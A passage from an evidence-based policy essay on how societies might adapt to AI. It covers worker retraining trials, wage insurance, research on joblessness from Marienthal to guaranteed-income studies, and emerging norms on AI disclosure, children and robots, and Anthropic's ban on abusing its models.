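- Nobody assigned the training at random. Trainees and comparison workers had earned nearly the same beforehand, which is reassuring, but caseworkers approved people for training and may have picked those they expected to succeed. Among workers from exposed occupations, 30% of trainees already had a job when they joined, compared with 20% of the comparison group.
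- Those trainees also spent about two quarters longer in the programme. The estimates don't subtract anything they could have earned in that time.

In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns against concluding that everyone should take a training course, because the programme studied mostly serves displaced workers on lower incomes.

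Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same programme. By their measure, 61% of people who received training improved their position, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Among all participants with adequate records, 45% returned to the industry they had left and 27% to the same occupation. Trainees received larger pay rises, but they had started on about half the pay of other participants and so had more room to recover. Jacobs and Canedy don't claim to have measured cause and effect either. They are concerned with the automation of routine tasks, but someone who moves into less routine office work may escape that and become more exposed to AI.

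### What earlier programmes achieved

Fear of automation led the US Congress to pass the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962. The programme retrained 1.9 million people over the next decade, according to Jacobs's essay *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. Men typically learned to be welders, car mechanics or machine-shop workers, and women learned clerical work. The mass unemployment many had feared did not arrive, and the programme increasingly served poor people instead of workers who had lost jobs to machines. Clerical work stayed in demand for decades but is now among the work most exposed to AI.

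The economist Orley Ashenfelter evaluated the programme in 1978 by comparing trainees' earnings with those of other workers. Men gained between $150 and $500 a year at first, but perhaps half as much after five years. Women gained between $300 and $600, with no sign of a decline.

Ashenfelter also noticed that trainees' pay had fallen shortly before they enrolled. Suppose a welder who normally earns $40,000 earns $30,000 in a bad year, takes a course and then earns $40,000 again. In a before-and-after comparison, the course appears to have raised the welder's pay by $10,000, even if it would have recovered without the course. A randomised trial avoids this mistake because the comparison group's pay recovers too.

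The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 led to such a test, with more than 20,000 participants. The evaluation by Howard Bloom and colleagues found that adults' earnings rose modestly, by very roughly 5–10% over two and a half years, while young people gained nothing. Jacobs describes the test as finding no significant improvement in employment or earnings, which is too harsh given the gains for adults.

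A later trial tested the Workforce Investment Act, the law that WIOA replaced. It offered some job-centre clients training money and counselling, some only counselling, and others only basic services. Jacobs reports that one-to-one counselling improved employment and earnings but training did not. Many people refused federal training money found courses elsewhere, so the trial may understate what training does for someone who would otherwise get none. The trial is still the better guide for a government deciding whether to fund more vouchers, because some of that money will always go to people who would have trained anyway.

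The programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade shows how much the length of follow-up matters. A 2012 evaluation, which Jacobs describes, found that participants were less likely than similar workers to have a job in the first two years, and still earned slightly less after four. But in a 2018 paper, Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went to stricter or more lenient investigators, and found that approved workers had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years, though by then the annual gain had disappeared.

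*What Works?*, by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018), combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes from many countries. On average, effects were close to zero in the first year and more positive after two or three years, especially for programmes that taught skills. The programmes also seemed to work better in recessions. By contrast, Hyman and colleagues found large gains almost immediately, in a strong labour market. Their results may reflect an unusual few years, or their matching may have missed some advantages that trainees had from the start. Either way, a government should not assume in its budget that every trainee will gain $1,470 a quarter.

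### Training designed with employers

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from sectoral training, short job training designed with employers in one industry that is hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations of eight American programmes, with 6,465 participants in total.

The programmes differed a lot in length. Per Scholas ran a 15-week course in information technology in New York. Year Up gave people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, often at a large company. Project QUEST in San Antonio supported students through one to three years of college, mostly to qualify them for jobs in health care.

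In the three evaluations of programmes lasting a year or less, second-year earnings rose by 14%, 29% and 39%. WorkAdvance, a shared model that four organisations tried, had the smallest gain, and Year Up had the largest. WorkAdvance was still raising earnings by 11% after five to six years, and Year Up by 34% in the fifth year. The foundation Arnold Ventures reports that Year Up participants were still earning $8,251 (30%) more in the seventh year. These figures cover everyone offered a place, including people who dropped out.

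Several features probably explain why sectoral programmes did better than general ones.

These programs trained people for better-paid work. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of participants working in its target industries, and most of the earnings gains in the trials came from higher hourly pay rather than from more people having jobs. By contrast, Jacobs cites research suggesting that about 40% of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support roles, such as nursing assistant. WIOA trainees also have to choose among roughly 75,000 courses with little information for comparing their results.

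The programmes taught skills that other employers could recognise. A firm has little reason to pay for such training if a competitor can then hire the worker away, so firms tend to provide too little of it. In the WorkAdvance trial, 54% of people offered a place at Per Scholas gained a relevant qualification, compared with 8% of the comparison group.

The programmes also screened applicants through reading and maths tests and required interviews, then helped participants find jobs and often stayed in touch afterwards. Because researchers drew lots only among applicants who had passed, this screening can't have inflated the measured gains. But the results apply to motivated people with adequate basic skills, so a programme open to everyone should produce smaller gains.

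Screening and help with finding a job don't seem to account for the whole effect. Two WorkAdvance providers initially placed many participants in jobs quickly, then began training more of them first, and people who enrolled later did better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the providers were also gaining experience.

Links with employers seem to help in other kinds of training too. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, 71% of apprentices and 71% of people on courses customised for an employer improved their position, compared with 58% of those with no training. Apprentices have to be hired first, so some of their advantage reflects whom employers choose. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, describes one in which training combined with a job referral raised earnings by 37% and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points.

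### Whether sectoral training can grow

Not every sectoral programme gets these results. One of the four WorkAdvance providers, St. Nick's Alliance, had little effect on earnings. The most successful was Per Scholas, which had run such training for years, while two organisations that were new to it had weaker results at first. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* rates the programme just below its top category because the programme still needs a trial at other sites. Year Up has better evidence on this point, since its effects were consistent across locations and groups of participants, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews such trials.

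Reviewers also disagree about how to interpret the trials. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates research, credits Project QUEST and Year Up with only one or two benefits each. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that some of the Clearinghouse's rules are arbitrary in this context and that it left out more recent reports of long-term gains. The long follow-ups are a good reason to side with Brookings, because gains lasting five or more years are rare in this field.

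Cost is a more serious obstacle. WorkAdvance providers spent between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant, and *Escalating Gains* puts Project QUEST's cost at $10,501 per participant. If a tenth of Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million vulnerable workers lost their jobs in one year, training them at Project QUEST's cost would take about $6.4 billion, nearly thirteen times annual WIOA spending on vouchers.

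The number of vacancies also limits how much retraining can help. If a hospital has 50 openings and a programme trains 50 people for them, the trainees may get jobs that other applicants would have had. This loss may not show up in a trial that compares trainees with other people, especially if the applicants who lost out aren't in the study. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) measured it in France by varying how many young graduates in each area received help finding a job. Some of the gains came at the expense of graduates who got no help. Expanding a programme is therefore safest where employers can't fill their vacancies, which is common in nursing.

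Per Scholas and Year Up prepared many people for junior jobs in IT and finance. These were good choices when the trials began but are now among the jobs most exposed to AI, a problem the trials could not cover. Work Shift's *A much-watched tech program aims to give alumni a second bite* describes Per Scholas trying to expand while technology skills become outdated very quickly. The way these programmes chose their courses may still be worth copying, even where the courses themselves are no longer suitable. A provider that talks to employers every month can drop a course when they stop hiring, whereas a college with a three-year syllabus will find out too late.

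The trials also enrolled mostly low-income adults and young people, and few middle-aged secretaries leaving a career. It is still unclear whether sectoral training works as well for the office staff in Manning and Aguirre's most vulnerable group, and the next trial should test this.

### Income during and after training

People can't finish a course if they can't pay the rent. Displaced workers in WIOA training are generally enrolled full-time, which leaves little time to earn, and unemployment benefits may run out before a long course ends. A living allowance can help. J-PAL's *Targeted job training programs* reports that mothers of young children in Colombia who received a larger stipend to help with childcare had higher incomes shortly after a course.

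Wage insurance makes up part of the difference between a displaced worker's old and new wages when they take a lower-paid job. For example, if someone who earned $40,000 finds work at $30,000, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay them $5,000 a year, usually for a limited period such as two years. Unlike unemployment benefit, it gives people a reason to take a job sooner, and they can then learn new skills on the job.

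The United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, report estimates that the scheme raised the probability of employment by 8–17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. The age limit allowed a good comparison, because workers just over and just under 50 are otherwise very similar.

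Results elsewhere have been weaker. In the 1990s, Canada ran a randomised trial of a more generous version, which offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who did so by only about four percentage points and hardly reduced unemployment benefit payments. Germany introduced a scheme for older workers in 2003, but few people used it. Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which Cheng and Schaal also list as wage insurance, instead subsidises firms that shorten their employees' hours rather than dismiss them.

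These schemes differed in age limits, deadlines and generosity, so the results don't show that wage insurance suits one country and not another. The American evidence makes it worth trying for older workers, who benefit least from long courses. Wage insurance can't help people who find no job, and it may encourage some to accept a poor job quickly when a longer course would have led to a better one.

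### How long a new job has to last

Retraining is an investment, and the time it takes to pay off is easy to calculate:

$$\text{years to recover the cost} = \frac{\text{cost of the course} + \text{earnings lost during it}}{\text{extra earnings per year}}$$

Suppose a course costs $8,000 and the trainee gives up $12,000 in pay to attend, for a total of $20,000. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is $5,880 a year, so recovering the cost takes 3.4 years. The training is worth its cost only if the new, higher-paying job lasts longer than that. The table applies this hypothetical $20,000 cost to other gains that Hyman and colleagues estimated.

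| Trainee | Extra earnings per year | Years to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker from an AI-exposed occupation | $5,880 | 3.4 |
| Aims for a more AI-exposed occupation | $4,156 | 4.8 |
| Aims for a less AI-exposed occupation | $9,088 | 2.2 |

The calculation assumes that the gain stays the same every year. If it shrinks by 15% a year, the average worker takes about 4.4 years to recover $20,000. If it shrinks by 30% a year, the extra earnings never add up to more than $19,600, so the course loses money however long the person works. The expected loss is the same if the gain holds steady but there is a 30% chance each year that AI takes over the job.

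Whether a course is worthwhile for a worker also depends on who pays. If the government covers the $8,000 course, the trainee recovers the lost $12,000 in about two years, although recovering both costs still takes 3.4 years. A worker may therefore have good reason to take a course that is a poor use of public money. But someone who has to pay the full cost may turn down a course that would be worthwhile for society, particularly if they have no savings.

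The sponsor of a retraining programme should choose the length of the course after estimating how long the new job is likely to last. A two-year nursing course is easier to justify if hospitals are likely to need nurses for a decade and the trainee plans to work that long.

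## Preparing for life with less paid work

A nursing course won't help a trainee find work if hospitals stop hiring nurses, so some proposals prepare people to live without a job. Vivancos, for example, predicts an "existential vacuum" when work disappears, and proposes psychological support and pilot communities to help people through it.

The case for preparing people for life with less paid work depends on whether losing work harms them even if they keep their income, and whether preparation can prevent that harm. If people miss only the money, a government can send them money. If they miss the work itself and no preparation makes up for it, sharing out the remaining jobs would be a better policy.

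### An Austrian village without work

Marienthal was a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929. Three-quarters of its families then depended on unemployment relief, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. Psychologists began visiting in late 1931, and Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the results in 1933 as *Marienthal*.

The people of Marienthal did less of almost everything, although many political activists had expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. Library loans fell by 49% in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. When the researchers asked men to record their day hour by hour, many could name almost nothing they had done between meals, and one wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." About two-thirds of the men walking down the main street stopped at least twice on the way, compared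 with 5 of 32 women.

Poverty explains a lot of this. The researchers sorted families by attitude and found that the "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), the "resigned" 30, those "in despair" 25 and the "apathetic" 19. Five schillings could decide whether a family repaired the children's shoes or kept the children at home. In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) predicted psychological collapse as the relief payments shrank.

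But poverty can't easily explain why the men lost track of time when their wives, who lived on the same household income, didn't. The women probably kept track because they still had a full day of housework. Several women also said they missed the factory for more than the money. When Jahoda returned in late 1933, she supported a government work scheme despite opposing the regime that ran it, because she thought only work could counter the resignation.

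The researchers had no similar village with a working factory for comparison. About sixty people, probably the more energetic ones, had left, so unemployment may have looked more harmful than it was. The historian Clavey (2019) adds that the study grew out of Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class, which may have made the team especially alert to political apathy.

### What a job provides besides pay

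Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and a reason to be active. People can get these elsewhere, but she thought they rarely get enough of them.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues pooled 106 studies of this theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023). The table shows how much less of each benefit unemployed and retired people had than employed people, in standard deviations. The last column shows how many standard deviations better someone's mental health tends to be if they have one standard deviation more of that benefit and the same amount of the others.

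| What a job provides | Shortfall among unemployed people | Shortfall among retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | None reported | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Structure for the day | 0.59 | None reported | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Retired people lack about as much of what work provides overall as unemployed people do, but they mostly lack contact and activity, which have the weakest links with mental health. They keep their status and are much better off financially than the unemployed. A programme that only fills people's days with activities may therefore address needs that matter less for mental health.

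These are correlations, and few of the studies included retired people. Depression can also cause someone to lose a job and make their days feel empty, which would produce the same pattern. All six benefits together account for only 19% of the variation in mental health.

### People who stop work with money and approval

People who lose a job don't choose to, and they usually lose income and other people's respect at the same time. Retired people and lottery winners help to separate the effects of not working from the effects of these other losses, because they can stop working and still have money and respect. If they do well, a society with little paid work could do well too, provided it shares out the income and stops looking down on people without jobs.

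*Changing Identity* (Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, 2014) used a long-running German survey to compare people who retired from unemployment with people who retired from a job. The unemployed became considerably more satisfied with their lives on retiring, while those who had jobs changed little on average. The unemployed had no job before or after, so the most likely explanation is that nobody expected them to have one any more. This suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect.

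Lottery winners provide only limited evidence about life without paid work. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But most Swedish winners of working age kept their jobs and worked only slightly less. Their experience shows that people can enjoy not needing a wage, but not how they would feel if they had no job to go to.

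*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Bangladesh that separated the effects of work from those of pay. The researchers randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. For two months, one group was paid to record what their neighbours were doing, for about seven and a half hours a week. Another received the same money without working, and the third received only a small fee for answering surveys. Compared with the third group, the paid job raised an index of wellbeing by 0.21 standard deviations. The money alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week unpaid.

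The study by Hussam and colleagues is the best evidence that work can matter apart from income, and a few hours a week were enough to produce a benefit. The workers felt more valuable to their families, but the study found little sign that companionship or serving the community explained the benefit. The setting was extreme, though. Bangladesh bars these refugees from formal jobs, and they reported spending about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle and doing similar "leisure" activities. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, so a job may also have brought unusual prestige. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result elsewhere.

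### A guaranteed income in Texas and Illinois

None of these studies prepared people for life without work. The closest large American experiment gave people money and let them decide how to use it. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, organised the study. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the results.

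In a randomized trial that began in November 2020, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised that income by about 40%.

- **Work.** Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Pathways to Work, a US government service that reviews such studies, lists a gap in payroll records of 3.7 points after a year and a half and 7 points more than a year later.
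- **Use of time.** Most of the extra time went on leisure. Recipients did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. Time with friends and family hardly changed either. The only change that stood out was less time with the boss, and even that could be chance.
- **Wellbeing.** Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year. The gain had largely gone by the second, and by the end they scored slightly below the comparison group, a difference that could be chance.

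The first year overlapped with the pandemic, when extra money may have been unusually reassuring. Even so, the fading gain suggests that cash alone may not give people a lasting sense of purpose.

Most recipients still needed a wage, so the experiment isn't evidence that free time made people miserable. They also knew the payments would stop, and they took more steps to find work in the final year. The experiment shows what people do when they have less need to work, but it provides very little evidence about what they would do with no prospect of a job.

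### Trials of a four-day week

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to run trials of a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay. According to NDTV, firms would have to maintain output and service levels, and could then make the shorter week permanent or let staff bank the hours saved as paid leave. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

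Firms have already run many such trials. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved, while staff at 12 comparison firms showed no similar change. But the firms had volunteered, and employees who hoped to keep their day off had a reason to report good results.

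A Swedish trial in the 2000s is more convincing because the researchers randomly chose which of 33 public-sector workplaces would cut working hours. Staff at the chosen workplaces worked 25% fewer hours on full pay for 18 months. Helena Schiller and colleagues (2017) found that they slept better and felt less stressed.

These are good reasons to shorten the working week, but someone who works four days still has colleagues, a wage and a job title. The trials therefore can't show whether people cope without work. They are more relevant to sharing the remaining work. If AI halved the hours of human work an economy needed, half the workforce could keep full-time jobs or everyone could work half-time.

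The case for sharing work is stronger if a small job brings most of the psychological benefit, and some evidence from outside the refugee camps suggests that it does. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed British adults and found that moving from no job to one of eight hours a week or less was associated with a drop of about 30% in the risk of mental health problems. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Some of these people may have found jobs because they were already recovering. Sharing also requires work that employers can divide, and shop shifts are easier to divide than the job of running a laboratory.

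### Why other people's jobs matter

In all the American and European trials, most adults around the participants had jobs, which affects how it feels not to have one. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that the unemployed might despair sooner in places where only some people were out of work, because they would compare themselves with their neighbours.

A simple equation shows the difficulty:

$$h = a + b\,s$$

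Here $h$ is the harm to someone without a job, $s$ is the share of adults around them who have one, $a$ is the harm that remains whatever $s$ is, and $b$ measures how much the harm depends on $s$. If a trial in a town where 80% of adults work found a harm of 0.5 standard deviations, very different values of $a$ and $b$ could produce that result.

| $a$ | $b$ | Harm when 80% work | Harm when 20% work |
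|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The top row describes a society where most of the harm from joblessness comes from stigma, which fades as joblessness becomes normal. In the bottom row, other people's jobs sustain things that everyone uses. For example, when wages stopped in Marienthal, the nursery school closed and the park became overgrown.

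Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more of the people around them were also unemployed, which supports the top row. But most people in those places still had jobs, so the result may not hold in a society where hardly anyone does.

The source of the money would also be different. Donors outside the community paid for the American experiment, but in a country with little paid work, everyone's income would depend on taxing the machines' owners, and people might worry about how long the payments would last.

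### What a pilot community would have to do

A pilot community could get closer to the right conditions, because most of its members would stop working at the same time, but Vivancos gives no design for one. To test preparation, a sponsor would need to randomly assign several similar towns to three groups. The first would get a guaranteed income, the second the same income plus the preparation, and the third neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what the preparation added. With only one town, a good result might be due to a local factor such as a popular mayor.

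Life satisfaction alone would be too narrow a measure. The researchers should also track depression and each of the benefits on Jahoda's list, and use diaries to record how people spend their time. They should note who does the housework and whether teenagers still make plans. In Marienthal, young people with apprenticeships described specific careers, while those without work wrote in general terms about a better world.

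Results from the first year of a pilot would probably be misleading. They looked too good in the American experiment. Marienthal's first year looked too bad, as its theatre club put on four productions in the year the factory closed and ten the year after. Three years of measurement is a sensible minimum, and the income should continue for years after that so that people don't spend the pilot preparing for it to end. Guaranteeing 1,000 adults in one town $30,000 a year for ten years would cost $300 million.

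Letting people volunteer for a pilot would bias its results upwards. Vivancos expects entrepreneurs, digital nomads, researchers and artists to embrace the change first, and they are probably better than most people at organising their own time. If 75% of volunteers but only 30% of all adults would be content without a job, the pilot would greatly overstate how many people would be content. Choosing participants at random from the volunteers would make the comparison fair, but the results would still apply only to people like them.

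People who leave can distort the results further. If 60 of 100 members are content and 30 of the other 40 move away, a survey of those who remain would find 60 out of 70 content, or 86%, even though the pilot had helped nobody else. Researchers would also have to follow those who leave.

Vivalt and colleagues reduced both problems. Their letters offered "$50 or more" a month, so people didn't apply expecting $1,000. They randomly assigned participants to groups only after everyone had enrolled. They still reached 96% of participants for the final survey.

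A smaller test has already taken place in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From 2020, Austria's employment service offered a job there to every resident who had been out of work for about a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, drew lots to decide who started first. The 62 participants gained income and several of the benefits on Jahoda's list. The same method could test preparation for life without work. When a large employer closes, a sponsor could pay all its former staff the same income and draw lots to decide who starts the preparation first.

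## Setting norms for dealing with AI systems

Courses and guaranteed incomes help people individually. Other proposals for living with AI concern shared rules of behaviour, which work only if many people follow them.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Queuing is an example, because someone who waits in line in one city will cut in line in another if everyone else there does. Reading every contract twice is only a habit, because it doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

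Legislatures make laws, and courts enforce them whatever people expect of each other. A parliament can change a law in a day, but it can't order people to change those expectations. A company's terms of use are narrower than a law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including through another company's app, but it doesn't cover what the same person does with a rival's chatbot.

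### What the proposed norms cover

The best-established proposal is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned using bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Neither law requires people to disclose that AI wrote a personal letter, such as a condolence letter, so that is left to norms.

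People also need rules about what to delegate to AI agents. In *The Ultimate Team-Up*, the chapter of Imagining the Digital Future's Elon University canvassing that includes Vivancos's essay, futurist John Smart proposes a "two-source rule", under which nobody should let a single AI make a critical decision, and anyone who gets different answers from two competing systems should pause. The rule won't catch mistakes that both systems make. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two pieces of software to make a binding contract without any person knowing, so someone who lets an agent shop for them would be wise to set a spending limit.

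Someone has to be accountable when an AI agent does harm. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Cultivating Human Agency*, Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation and management, wants accountability to stay with people and institutions, and expects "The AI suggested it" to become a common excuse. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law settles how a model's developer, the firm that built an app on it and the user should share the blame.

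Some decisions may need to stay entirely with people. Tracey Follows, another contributor to the chapter, wants everyone to be able to understand, challenge and override automated decisions that affect them. European data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that other laws allow. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. Rehn adds that human review has to be "a real pause", but evidence on automation bias suggests it often isn't.

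The strictest proposal for AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, comes from the American charity Common Sense Media, which recommends that nobody under 18 use them. California chose a weaker rule, in force since January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and must try to keep sexual material from children. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Alexandra Samuel, a technology analyst in the Elon canvassing, wants companies to show all users how their habits are changing and how this relates to their wellbeing.

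Other proposals concern how people should treat AI. Smart wants the public to support companies that treat their models well, and expects AI systems to eventually claim consciousness and gain rights. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

### Whether disclosure improves trust

Supporters of disclosing AI use hope it will help people trust AI by the right amount. In 13 experiments summarised in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. They attribute this to others seeing the work as less legitimate. In one experiment, students trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor disclosed grading with AI.

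Who readers think wrote a text can affect their judgment of it more than the text itself. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research in which people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labeled as human-written. In another study, readers preferred AI-written answers until they learned that AI had written them.

A fall in trust when text is labeled as AI-generated isn't necessarily a failure, but the label alone doesn't help readers tell whether the text is accurate. They would learn more from the AI's error rate on that kind of work, or from knowing whether a person had checked the facts.

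The wording of a disclosure also affects trust. In the news experiment reported in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), only detailed disclosures lowered trust, although readers said they preferred detail or the option to see it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which readers speculated about who had written unlabeled text, and adding a label settled their suspicions and raised trust. Abstracts written entirely by AI still scored lowest.

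These results give people a reason to say nothing, or as little as possible. Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure as an "honour" system, since nobody could check it. One planned to keep the statement "high level", which the news experiment suggests is the version that costs least. Someone who cares only about being trusted will disclose if

$$C_{\text{admit}} < q \times C_{\text{caught}}$$

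where $C_{\text{admit}}$ is the trust lost by admitting AI use, $C_{\text{caught}}$ is the trust lost if someone else reveals it, and $q$ is the chance of that happening. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure costs more than admission. If admission costs 16 points and exposure 24, honesty pays only when the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. As AI text becomes harder to recognise, that chance falls. A norm of disclosure is therefore likely to last only if admitting to ordinary uses stops costing much.

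Companies are also tempted to hide their use of AI. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) tested sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. Few companies would give up that much revenue voluntarily, so the law needs to require disclosure.

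### Children with robots and chatbots

Children readily treat robots as social beings. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that hidden researchers controlled. An experimenter then put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was afraid of the dark. Most of the children thought it had feelings and could be a friend, and just over half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. But they also thought people could buy and sell it.

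Children may also give in to robots. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked children aged 7 to 9 to compare the lengths of lines. The children got 87% right when alone and 75% right in a room with three robots that gave the same wrong answers. Of their mistakes with the robots present, about three quarters matched the robots' answers. Adults didn't follow the robots.

Giving a teaching machine a body doesn't seem to improve the teaching much. In a trial with 194 Dutch children aged five and six, Paul Vogt and colleagues (2019) found that those who had English lessons with a robot and a tablet learned no more words than those with only the tablet. But conversation can help. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) found that young children understood a story better when a voice assistant asked them questions about it, and that this helped about as much as when an adult did.

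Children in a Japanese shopping centre blocked a robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 of the children who had done this. Most saw the robot as more like a person than a machine, and about half thought it could notice the abuse. Their reasons included curiosity, enjoyment and seeing other children do it. Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) reduced the abuse by programming the robot to recognise situations where abuse was likely and move towards adults.

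One concern about AI companions is that people will become too attached to them. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two chatbot conversations, one warm and personal and the other openly mechanical. More children preferred the warm one, and those who did tended to be more anxious and to have worse relationships with family and friends. Children who most need to be reminded that a chatbot isn't human may therefore be especially reluctant to hear it.

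None of this shows that AI companions make children lonely, because lonely children may seek them out. In the best trial so far, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this is also a correlation.

### Whether children should grow up with humanoid AGIs

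The experiments give little support for Vivancos's idea that children need shared classrooms to learn to recognise minds in machines. Children attributed feelings to Robovie after 15 minutes, even though people were controlling it, so they hardly need years of practice. They seem to need more help judging when a machine has no mind.

Shared classrooms might still teach children to treat machines considerately, but the children in the shopping centre kicked the robot even though they already saw it as human-like. Having adults nearby seems to have protected the robot better. The conformity experiment suggests a larger danger, because a persuasive, always patient AGI made by a company could influence a child more than three small robots did.

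These studies lasted between a few minutes and several weeks, and the robots were far less capable than an AGI, so they can't predict the effects of a whole childhood. A failed childhood experiment also can't be undone. A school that wants to try this could begin with short, supervised lessons, using a robot that tells pupils it is a machine and doesn't encourage them to keep secrets. A second class should have the same lessons without the robot. The school would need to check whether pupils follow the robot's wrong answers and whether they spend less time with friends. It would also need to decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

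### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's models, effective 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule applies only in "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. People may still get frustrated, argue, write dark fiction or test the model.

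The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) reports that Claude will enforce the rule against cruel behaviour mainly by ending conversations. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. Someone could presumably open a new chat, so the rule may do more to state a norm than to prevent such behaviour.

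EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* links the ban to the company's research into whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, though the policy doesn't mention "model welfare", the idea that AI systems might deserve some of the protection we give living things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that nobody knows whether the models are conscious. The case for the ban is precautionary, since users lose almost nothing if they can't abuse a chatbot, while abuse could do serious harm if the chatbot has feelings.

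Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks such protection is dangerous. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, made three objections to the company's approach:

- Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, then treats Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a sign that it might have an inner life.
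- Training Claude to act like an ethical person with its own preferences makes it look as if it has a self that deserves protection.
- Consciousness probably depends on biology, because it seems to have evolved to keep living bodies alive.

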